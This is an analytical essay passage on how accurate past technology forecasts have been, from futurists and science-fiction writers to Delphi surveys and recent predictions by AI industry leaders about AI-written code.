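| Bryan Caplan, economist | Memory | Public bets, by his own count | 23 of 23 |

Luu also read internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s by Bill Gates and Nathan Myhrvold. Luu didn't score the memos because they gave no dates, but found their description of the coming internet remarkably accurate.

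The futurists' most common mistake was to extend a trend without asking what drove it. Because phone lines were getting cheaper, Dixon concluded that homes would have a great many by 2005, although he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly. Toffler predicted that people would colonise the ocean well before 2000. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year annually, and that within a decade it would grow by more than a year annually. Luu found that the rate was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that the curve was flattening. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved his deadline to 2029.

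Luu informally reviewed well-known pessimists, including Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass famine in the 1970s, and found them no more accurate than the optimists. Many made predictions too vague to score, and most of the others predicted collapses that didn't happen.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky wanted to test a common objection to long-range thinking about AI, that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future. He paid the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for correct predictions.

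Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and extracted every technology prediction it could find. Graders gave a prediction 2 points if it was clearly right, 1 if it had nearly come true or was hard to judge, and 0 if it was clearly wrong. They also rated difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 ("prescient, no trend to go off"). Arb offered readers $5 for every cell in its data they could correct. In Arb's report, *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, Leech (2022) concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

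The table below uses Karnofsky's counts of predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. His own percentages leave out the ambiguous cases. The rows that count near misses as wrong, and those that cover effects on the economy or culture, are calculated from his counts.

| | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / ambiguous | 23 / 29 / 14 | 129 / 148 / 48 | 19 / 41 / 7 |
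| Share right | 44% | 47% | 32% |
| Share right if near misses count as wrong | 35% | 40% | 28% |
| Technology alone | 73% | 51% | 41% |
| Technology's effect on the economy or culture | 32% | 40% | 19% |
| Difficult predictions (4 or 5) | 48% | 58% | 6% |

Asimov's best predictions are impressive. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would "be in the works". He also predicted that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. But he expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983. Karnofsky found that Heinlein mixed outlandish claims about space travel with safe predictions, such as that nobody would invent time travel.

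### What Karnofsky and Luu disagree about

Karnofsky concludes that the record looks "fine", since three entertainers were guessing casually about a world decades away and two of them were right nearly half the time. He argues that forecasts of advanced AI should do better because they draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers and thousands of hours of analysis, and that even a record like Asimov's would justify taking them seriously. Luu, who graded Kaku, Kurzweil and Dixon as right 10% of the time or less, thinks Karnofsky's assessment is too generous at every step.

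Luu objects to leaving out near misses, because a near miss is still a miss. Counting them as misses lowers the three writers' scores by only 3 to 9 percentage points, and Luu accepts that they would still easily beat the futurists from Wikipedia.

Scores depend more on what counts as a prediction. Arb marked as unambiguously right a passage saying that the computer's power to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". Luu would exclude that passage because nothing could have proved it false, and would also exclude statements that an existing problem such as pollution would get worse. Amodei's sentence about a swarm that "could be capable" of taking over the internet resembles the creativity passage. Luu would not score it, and a more generous grader might one day mark it right.

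Arb also split sentences into separate predictions where Luu would not. In a 1986 book about life in 2019, Clarke listed jobs that the descendants of factory robots would do. Arb scored each job separately, giving Clarke credit for undersea exploration, heavy construction, crime fighting and nuclear inspection, but not for companionship. Under Luu's rule, the whole sentence counts as one wrong prediction.

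Such choices proved unstable when Jonny Spicer tried to automate the grading in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*. An AI model found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same Asimov newspaper article on different runs, and a newer model found 12 to 17. In Spicer's main run, ten predictions matched Arb's, and seven of those got the same score. Spicer had already adjusted the instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's.

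Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about how obvious the correct predictions were. Karnofsky thinks Asimov's were detailed and surprising. Arb's difficulty ratings seem to support him, but Asimov and Clarke were right slightly more often on difficult predictions than on all predictions, and a good measure of difficulty should show the reverse. The graders knew the outcomes, and it is easier to call a prediction "prescient" once it has come true. Hindsight can also work against a forecaster. Leech recalled often smirking at a claim before realising that it had come true under a different name.

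Neither man picked his main sample by its results, but Wikipedia's list consists of people who became famous for selling visions of the future, which probably favours boldness. Clarke accounts for 325 of Arb's 458 resolved predictions, and Karnofsky says many of them concern the details of rocketry. Clarke knew that subject well, and predicting it is quite a different task from describing society in 2019.

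Karnofsky and Luu are partly answering different questions. Karnofsky asks whether old predictions carried any information about the future, and they did. Readers could seldom have relied on a particular prediction, though, which is the question Luu addresses. Someone deciding whether to think about AI risk at all needs Karnofsky's answer, but a legislator who has heard that a specific disaster will happen by 2030 needs Luu's.

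Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about whether more effort produces better forecasts. Karnofsky relies on a long Open Philanthropy report that put the chance of "transformative AI" (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) at about 50% by 2055. Luu replies that the model's output ranged from 34% to 88%, depending mainly on how much cheaper computing would become, and that this input was a guess by someone without deep expertise in chips. Luu's criticism of the method is fair, but AI has since progressed faster than most forecasters expected, and if the report's date was wrong, it was probably too late.

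### When machines would think

The early AI researchers knew their field better than anyone, but they were badly wrong about dates. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) starts its case studies with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, whose organisers thought a hand-picked group could make a significant advance in one summer. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had helped to write one of the first AI programs, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human would exist in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

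Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. By 1985 a chess machine had earned a master's rating, as Wiener's friends had expected, but no machine could hold an ordinary conversation or tidy a room. Turing came closer with his 1950 prediction that by about 2000 a computer would fool 30% of its questioners in a short typed conversation. Language models did so in the 2020s.

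Such stories prove little on their own, because people repeat the most embarrassing ones. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI, which researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) had gathered by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a time for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint where the predictor gave a range.

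Armstrong and Sotala expected people to be poor at predicting when something will be invented. People become good judges when they get quick feedback on repeated, similar tasks, and nobody gets feedback on a predicted date while the invention doesn't exist. Armstrong and Sotala added that people can estimate how long hard work will take but not when an insight will come. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, which mathematicians seldom tried to predict a date for solving.

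"How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To", a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, reported that predictions of when AI would arrive were commonly 50 years apart. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones gave. The paper found no support for the idea that forecasters tend to predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy. It also claimed that experts' predictions were indistinguishable both from non-experts' and from 15 older predictions that had already failed.

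The claim about experts came from a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority". Kurzweil and four others were counted as both experts and non-experts. The journalist who wrote the *Life* article was counted as an expert, and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was not. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public.

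Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* estimates the gap between the predictions of general-AI researchers and those of other AI researchers at about 5 to at least 60 years, depending on whether the most or the least optimistic members of each group are compared. This gap doesn't show which group was more accurate, because people who work on general AI probably chose to do so because they think it is near.

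After the correction, every group except "everyone else" still favored a horizon of 10 to 25 years, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports a correlation of only 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the predicted number of years until AI. If forecasters had kept predicting the same date, the predicted wait would have shrunk each year and the correlation would be strongly negative. But most of the predictions are recent, so they are weak evidence about forecasters' long-run habits.

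The tendency to predict human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead doesn't mean that the forecasts are wrong. Anyone who made that prediction in 2010 was predicting AI between 2026 and 2035, which no longer looks foolish. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the collection, the median year by which people thought AI more likely than not is 2037. The comparison with failed predictions was also weak, because by 2012 a prediction could have failed only if its date had passed, which excluded most of the long-range ones.

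Selection also affects the impression that AI's pioneers were overconfident. The collection's six pre-1980 predictions were unusually optimistic, but the responses to a larger early survey were not. Simon and Minsky are famous partly because they made bolder predictions than their colleagues would have.

### What forecasters get right

Forecasters have been better at predicting what machines would eventually do than when they would do it. The conversational machines Turing predicted and the software Kurzweil predicted both arrived later than the two men expected. Scientific American, looking back at Asimov's 1964 predictions, found that almost every new technology takes longer to arrive than science-fiction writers imagine.

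The pattern of predictions coming true late depends on which predictions people remember. O'Neill expected many space colonies by about 2010, and Clarke imagined fusion-powered factories extracting metals from the sea, perhaps before 2000. Neither exists, and articles about visionaries who were ahead of their time seldom mention these predictions. The pattern is therefore most reliable for computing. Even there, a listener can't correct for it by adding ten years to every date, since AI has mostly progressed faster than recent forecasts predicted.

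Social effects have been harder to foresee than technology. Across the three science-fiction writers, Arb judged 51% of the clear-cut predictions about technology alone to be right, against 35% of those about its effect on the economy or culture. All three did worse on social effects. Asimov expected a worldwide propaganda drive for birth control, and Scientific American attributes several of his misses to a lack of will rather than of technology. Selection is a smaller worry here because Arb took every prediction it could find, but its graders already knew the outcomes when they sorted the predictions into categories. It is less certain that dates are easier to foresee than social effects, because most of the writers' predictions had no date and nobody has scored the two separately on the same set of forecasts. If social effects are the hardest to foresee, a warning of mass unemployment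 by 2030 is especially easy to get wrong, because it has to be right about the technology, the date and how employers respond.

Deep knowledge of a field seems to help, though the evidence is thin. Yegge, Gates and Myhrvold were industry insiders, and Luu recalls that by 2010 data inside Google made the importance of mobile phones obvious. But Luu chose these people because they had been right. He replies that Yegge kept being right after Luu first noticed him, but that supports only Yegge's record. Steve Ballmer had information as good as his predecessors' at Microsoft, yet he said the iPhone had "no chance" of a significant market share. Simon and Minsky knew more about AI than almost anyone, and their predictions also failed. Caplan won his 23 bets mostly by taking the safe side against people who had made extreme claims. That skill can expose a bad forecast but will rarely give early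 warning of a large change.

Luu is most confident that applying one big idea to everything makes predictions worse, whether or not the idea is correct. Kurzweil, Kaku and Toffler all did this. Luu reached this view before reading Tetlock's work on forecasting tournaments, which came to a similar conclusion from very different data. Luu's own sample could not have established the claim, because futurists often become famous for a big idea, and Wikipedia's list has few people without one to compare. Kurzweil's belief in exponential progress led him to expect machines that talk, translate and paint when many people thought them fanciful. It also led him to wrong predictions about lifespans, although he could have plotted the figures and seen that they were not exponential.

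## How organised technology foresight exercises turned out

In a foresight exercise, an institution or panel forecasts how technology will develop. Governments pay for these exercises to help decide which research to fund, and a panel following a set method ought to do better than a single futurist. Evaluators have checked thousands of these forecasts and report success rates between 14% and 76%, with much of the difference coming from what they counted as a success.

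### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and co-founder of the Hudson Institute think tank, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. The book is mostly scenarios, but it also lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely in the last third of the twentieth century.

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how eight experts graded the list after the century ended. Each expert graded every item on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", as in "What were they thinking?". Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was at least "Okay", meaning a good prediction that had come true. About 45 of the 100 forecasts met this standard. The panel gave high marks to the business use of computers and to satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and its lowest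 marks to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those about computers and communication were correct, and no other field did better than 50%. He attributes the difference to a trend that forecasters could extend. By 1967, computing components had been getting steadily better and cheaper for years, and falling costs let more people experiment, which led to further improvements.

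It is easier to see in hindsight which technological trends of the 1960s would last. John Kay, a British economist, points out that a writer in 1966 who projected the past pace of change in materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the one area where such a writer would have expected too little. Several fields had impressive trends in 1967, but only electronics kept going at that rate.

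The 45% figure is an average of quite different opinions. Muehlhauser (2016), who re-examined the result for Open Philanthropy in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, noted that some panellists accepted far more forecasts than others. They agreed most about plainly worded items, such as the satellite broadcasts, and least about vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

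Muehlhauser accepted Albright's grades and asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that for each item one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the items to come true, or only that they thought most of the items likely. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That range is 17% to 83%, so the items on the first list should all be above 83%.

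The forecasters were overconfident whether they gave each item a 90%, 83% or 65% chance of coming true. If 45 came true, their average Brier scores, where lower is better, would be 0.45, 0.39 and 0.29 respectively. The 65% figure is the lowest Muehlhauser considers, and they would have scored 0.25 by giving every item a 50% chance.

### How a Delphi survey works

In a panel that meets face to face, the most senior or most talkative member can sway the others. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation set up to assist the US Air Force, developed the Delphi survey in the 1950s and 1960s partly to avoid the weaknesses of such panels, according to the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010). In a Delphi survey, experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again.

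Japan has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since 1971, the longest record of any country. For the twelfth survey, eight expert panels first wrote 836 topics covering the years to 2055, according to *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024), a call for participants from Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP). Each topic is a short statement of something that might be achieved, such as the development of an HIV vaccine. In the first round, experts said how important each topic was and when they thought it would happen. NISTEP then put the same questions to everyone who had answered in the first round.

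Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that experts' answers moved closer together in the second round of an earlier survey, especially on dates. For about 20% of topics, the expected date shifted later by two or three years. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, explains that the published forecast is the median, the year by which half of the respondents expect the topic to be realised.

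People may move their forecasts towards the group's because they have learned something or because they don't like to stand out, and the survey results don't show which. The median also hides a minority who may be right. In the sixth survey, the median forecast for cloning livestock from ordinary body cells was 2015. Researchers in Scotland announced Dolly, a sheep cloned in this way, in February 1997, just after the experts had filled in the questionnaire. If an expert had answered "next year", it would have barely shifted the median.

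Participants also drop out. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues invited 32 experts to a Delphi to choose research questions about AI forecasting. Fifteen took part and 12 finished the second round.

### What became of Japan's forecasts

For the ninth survey, twelve panels looked back at the first five surveys, which had contained 4,320 topics. They classed each topic as fully realised, partly realised or not realised. Yokoo reports that around 70% had been at least partly realised. The Institute for Future Technology's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the position roughly 20 years after each survey:

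| Survey | Year of check | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 2nd (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 3rd (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 4th (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 5th (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of fully realised topics fell with every survey, but this doesn't show that the experts got worse. The surveys look 30 years ahead, so some topics were not yet due when they were graded. Experts expected 24% of the topics in the first survey to be realised in the short term, but fewer than 2% of those in the fifth. The later surveys also included more topics about widespread use, which depends on society as well as technology, and graders often rated topics "partly" realised.

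The panels could be generous in judging a topic "partly realised". Yokoo lists 13 topics from the fifth survey that came true more than five years early, all of them only partly. They include space tourism and AI that mimics the brain's thought processes, which the panels considered partly achieved by the end of 2009. Another was the use of cleaner technology to help bring the Earth's heat budget into balance, though few climate scientists would have agreed that this was under way.

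The panels also did not compare the predicted years with the actual ones, because it was often hard to say when something had happened. The 70% therefore shows that most of what the experts listed came about in some form, but not that they knew when it would. The Institute for Future Technology's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), a newer check, covered 1,596 topics from the fifth to seventh surveys. Researchers searched press releases and news reports, sent doubtful cases to experts and had panels settle the rest. They also found that about 70% of the topics had been at least partly realised.

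Technical difficulty was the most common reason forecasts failed, and in medicine it accounted for more than three quarters of failures. Cost mattered more in energy, transport and space. In communications, a rival technology often arrived first. Respondents to the fifth survey expected a worldwide ISDN network, a digital form of the telephone system, by 2004, but by then the internet had made it unnecessary. Other forecasts failed because of social obstacles or because there was hardly any demand.

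Some forecast dates moved later in successive surveys. In the 1977 survey, experts expected a way of preventing cancer from spreading through the body by 1993. The 1992 survey covered this under two headings, with forecast dates of 2007 and 2011. The ninth survey, published in 2010, gave 2023 for the technique and 2032 for general use. But experts were too cautious about other parts of biology. In the fifth survey, they expected 46 life-science topics to be realised after 2010, and 29 of those were at least partly realised by the end of 2009.

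### Forecasts graded on their dates

The Tauri Group, an American consultancy that later became Bryce Space and Technology, graded forecasts on timing. It first worked for the US Department of Defense, which wanted to know which forecasting methods to trust. Its rule allows a forecast to be early or late by up to 30% of the time between the prediction and the predicted date. For example, a 1990 prediction of an invention in 2000 succeeded if the invention appeared between 1997 and 2003.

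*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) covers about 300 forecasts. Of the nine attributes tested, only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. About 38% of forecasts that looked up to ten years ahead succeeded, against 14% of those that looked further. The study also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, though the data did not show why.

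According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the Tauri Group then enlarged the collection in 2012, taking 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents. Its analysts found 2,092 specific enough to assess and verified 1,055. Forecasts based on numerical trends again did better than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. The analysts could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed.

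In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, this forecast correctly showed a machine overtaking Garry Kasparov, then the strongest human player, in 1997.

The third study, which Open Philanthropy commissioned, covered only forecasts of ten years or more and went beyond technology. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 761 assessable forecasts from 16 documents, among them *The Year 2000*, and verified 435. Kahn and Wiener did a little worse than under Albright's panel, with 12 successes out of 32. Across all the documents, 35% of the forecasts succeeded. The methods with enough forecasts to compare were:

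| Method | Forecasts verified | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and gaming | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

Each row draws on only a few documents, so it is hard to tell whether a high score reflects a good method or a good report. One NASA study, which got 19 of 28 forecasts right, supplied half of the successes for quantitative trends. A United Nations study of agriculture that used the same method got 2 of 10 right.

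The 16% is poor evidence about experts in general, because nearly all the expert opinion came from one 1964 RAND report, an early Delphi survey. Some of the report's forecasts are also baffling. One was that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had appeared in 1942. The researchers assumed that they had misunderstood this forecast.

Mullins concludes that every method beat an uninformed guess, which would succeed 21% of the time. The data don't support this for expert opinion. After she removed a few outliers, 17% of the expert forecasts succeeded. Her test assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing unless the data strongly showed otherwise. With 58 forecasts, the data weren't strong enough to show that the experts were worse than guessing, but this doesn't mean they were better.

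Her data show that it is harder to get the date right than the event. Of the 423 forecasts in her statistical analysis, the predicted event had happened in 236 cases (56%), and within the allowed window in 152 (36%). She found no general tendency to predict events too early or too late, but she could measure that only for events that happened. The other 187 predictions may all have been too early.

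About a third of the forecasts in Mullins's sample succeeded, whether they looked 10, 15 or 30 years ahead, while Fye and colleagues had found that only 14% succeeded beyond ten years. A likely reason for the difference is the choice of documents, since Open Philanthropy had picked Mullins's partly for analytical rigour. Subject matter does not explain it, because the technology forecasts in Mullins's sample succeeded 37% of the time. The scoring rule also matters. It gives a 10-year forecast a window six years wide and a 30-year forecast a window 18 years wide, so an equal success rate still means larger errors at the longer horizon.

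Forecasts about the economy did worst, at 18%. Those about population did best, at 41%.

### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), both of the US Army Research Laboratory, reported a far higher figure in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five works published between 1991 and 2000, one of which was a novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts they felt qualified to judge, giving partial credit for partial success. The average score was 0.76 out of 1.

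The rule was lenient about timing and use. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any developed country had a system that had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. It didn't matter if the technology had arrived 15 years early or if no army had adopted it. These were claims about capability, in the sense used earlier for Amodei's swarm. Kott and Perconti chose this rule because whether an army fields a weapon depends on politics and wars as well as on technology.

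They also rewrote the hedged forecasts as definite ones, so a statement that a technology might be available if research went well became a statement that it would be available. This probably lowered the score, since some of the conditions may never have been met. Leaving out statements too vague to assess probably raised the score.

Forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems again did better, averaging 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and protection. Forecasts about weapons fired at visible targets scored 0.50. Forecasts about computing and information have done better in every one of these collections that compared technologies, though the collections used quite different rules.

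Kott and Perconti describe another successful long-range forecast. In 1981, a Delphi panel predicted which of 18 developments in mental health care would happen within 30 years, and it was right about 13. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

Put side by side, the studies show how much the rule matters:

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
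|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Average grade of "Okay" or better | 45% |
| Yokoo | 4,320 | At least partly realised, at any date | About 70% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Within 30% of the horizon | 38% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | Within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | Available somewhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

The three studies that set no window around a predicted date have the three highest rates. Open Philanthropy later reviewed these exercises and found it hard to learn much from any of them, because few forecasters had given probabilities and there was usually no baseline to show whether a forecast had been difficult.

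### Whether an exercise was useful

An exercise can be accurate without being useful, but evaluators of national programmes often conflate the two. Kott and Perconti did so to a small extent when they also reported that 89% of their forecasts were correct in the sense of having pointed to promising directions for research. That figure is useful to a research manager, but it is weak evidence of whether the forecasts came true.

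NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査の概要* (2024) describes Japan's twelfth foresight survey as a source of evidence for science policy and a platform on which ministries, funders, universities and companies can discuss the future. Judging the survey by that aim would require finding out whether decisions improved. Yoda (2012), in *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making*, came closer to this by asking experts who had taken part in five Japanese exercises how much they thought the exercises had influenced policy. Their answers are a sensible starting point, but people who gave up their time to a survey may want to believe it mattered, and influence on policy doesn't show that decisions improved.

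The British government's Foresight programme began in 1994 and for most of its history has published studies of themes such as flooding and obesity. Such reports can't be given a hit rate, so it makes more sense to ask what officials did with them. The programme's Horizon Scanning Centre also commissioned a collection of forecasts called Delta Scan, which a National Academies committee reviewed in 2010. The committee called it "insightful" but "not particularly surprising", because it kept mostly to well-understood technologies and paid too little attention to unlikely events. Forecasts of that kind will probably score well but tell readers little that is new.

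A forecast's influence can also distort measures of its accuracy. If a ministry funds whatever a survey ranks as important, the survey helps its own predictions come true. Yokoo found that topics with low importance ratings were generally realised less often, which might reflect the funding that followed the ratings or the experts' good judgement. Warnings can have the opposite effect when they prompt action that prevents the predicted harm.

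Kahn and Wiener wrote that uncertainty was usually too great for detailed prediction more than five or ten years ahead, as Muehlhauser shows in his notes on their book. They thought long-range studies mainly provided context for shorter-range ones and helped policymakers prepare for several possible futures. That caution seems inconsistent with their 90% confidence in a list of inventions 33 years away.

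### One speaker's warning at 1, 5 and 20 years

Nearly all the forecasts in these studies were statements that something would happen. Giving human extinction a 10% chance is a different kind of claim, and a 38% success rate is no reason to raise that 10%. The record applies best to speakers who expect the harm, or the technology that would cause it, and who say so clearly, since Mullins dropped forecasts that used terms such as "perhaps".

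A one-year warning is mostly a claim about timing, which is what experts are worst at predicting. Fye and colleagues grouped forecasts of one to five years together and found that about 38% succeeded, so a listener might start by giving a flat prediction that AI will do something within a year about a 40% chance of coming true. Their rule for success allowed a one-year forecast less than four months' error either way, so some of the failures will have been near misses. If the year passes without the predicted event, a listener can sensibly conclude that the date was wrong, but perhaps not much more.

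For a five-year forecast, the rule allows an error of 18 months, and the success rate is the same. The subject of a warning probably matters more than the date. Claims about future AI capabilities belong to the field with the best record. Claims about jobs and growth depend on the economy, where Mullins found the worst record, though the forecasts she assessed were for at least ten years ahead. The science-fiction writers also did worse on the social effects of technology than on the technology itself.

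Forecasts of when something would happen were very unreliable 20 years ahead. Between one in seven and about one in three came true within six years of the predicted date. But forecasters did well at predicting whether a technology would exist at all, particularly if it handled information. The record therefore supports a warning that somebody will have built a dangerous kind of AI by 2046 more than a warning that disaster will come in 2046.

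None of these studies counted the technologies that forecasters failed to foresee. Kott and Perconti consider such failures just as serious as false predictions, since a weapon that nobody listed can catch a country unprepared. Likewise, if a danger appears on no panel's list, that is weak evidence that it does not exist.

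## What technology leaders predicted about AI, and what happened

Many people know that Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and that Elon Musk has been promising driverless cars for a decade. Few remember that Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, correctly predicted in 2025 that AI models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. People are more likely to remember bold predictions that failed than less dramatic ones that came true, so a success rate based on famous predictions would make technologists look less accurate than they are.

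In *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review, Jessica Taylor graded 12 AI predictions that came due in 2025 and judged ten false or mostly false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. Taylor warns of a selection effect, because people who make striking near-term predictions tend to be the ones who expect AI to be impressive. Those who expect slow progress mostly give distant dates, or none, so they can't have been proved wrong yet.

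Some less prominent forecasters did better. The essay *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot* credits the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford with "very, very accurate" predictions for 2025. Cotra was a little more critical of her own predictions in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, writing that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and had greatly underestimated how much money AI companies would make.

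Each prediction whose deadline has passed gets one of four verdicts. It is **met** if the event happened in time, **late** if it happened after the deadline, and **missed** if it still hadn't happened by December 2026. It **cannot be judged** if the wording is so loose, or the facts so private, that two fair graders could disagree. A prediction that something won't happen by a certain date is met if the date passes without it.

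### Amodei on AI writing 90% of the code

On 10 March 2025, a moderator at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked Dario Amodei whether AI would help people do more or leave them living on a basic income. Amodei used programming as his example. According to the Council's transcript, he thought the world was three to six months from a point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially ..." of it. He said programmers would still have to decide what the software should do, how to design it and whether it was secure.

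The deadlines were therefore 10 September 2025 and 10 March 2026. The first claim is a forecast ("I think we'll be there"), but the second commits the speaker to very little because it contains "may". Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, quoted the "may" but wrote in the opening summary that AI would be doing all new coding "within months". Fore also reported that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, expected AI to write 20–30% of code, not 90%.

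Amodei was predicting a very large change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code before February 2025.

In September 2025, when the first deadline fell, Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". Several news articles reported the "absolutely true" claim without this qualification.

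Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, checked the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, using Amodei's public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged code across the company, and about 90% on a minority of teams. (Merged code is code added to the shared version that colleagues use or customers receive.) Redwood concluded that the prediction had probably failed, and was more troubled that Amodei had not clearly said so. The reviewer took AI risk seriously, and put the chance that misaligned AI will take over the world within ten years at about 20%.

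AI's share of the code then rose quickly. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said he had not written any code for more than two months. He said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code in the rest of the company, but a spokesperson put the figure at 70–90% (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar figure for code that OpenAI's models had written or co-written (*RSI Is the New AGI*).

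AI wrote a much smaller share of other programmers' code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI's share of new code at Google rose from 50% in autumn 2025 to 75% in April 2026. Nolan cites a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of the new Python functions that Americans posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026) reports that AI generated 47% of new code in a 2026 survey of developers by the software company JetBrains.

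Amodei said "the code" without saying whose. The verdict changes with the answer:

| Whose code | What counts | Share that AI wrote | Verdict on 90% by September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's heaviest users of AI | Merged lines | About 90% in October 2025 | Met, or late by weeks |
| All of Anthropic | Merged lines | About 50% in October 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Missed, but close by May 2026 |
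| All of Anthropic | Anything useful, including scripts run once | Nearer 90% than 50% in October 2025 | Cannot be judged |
| Google | New code that engineers approved | 75% in April 2026 | Missed |
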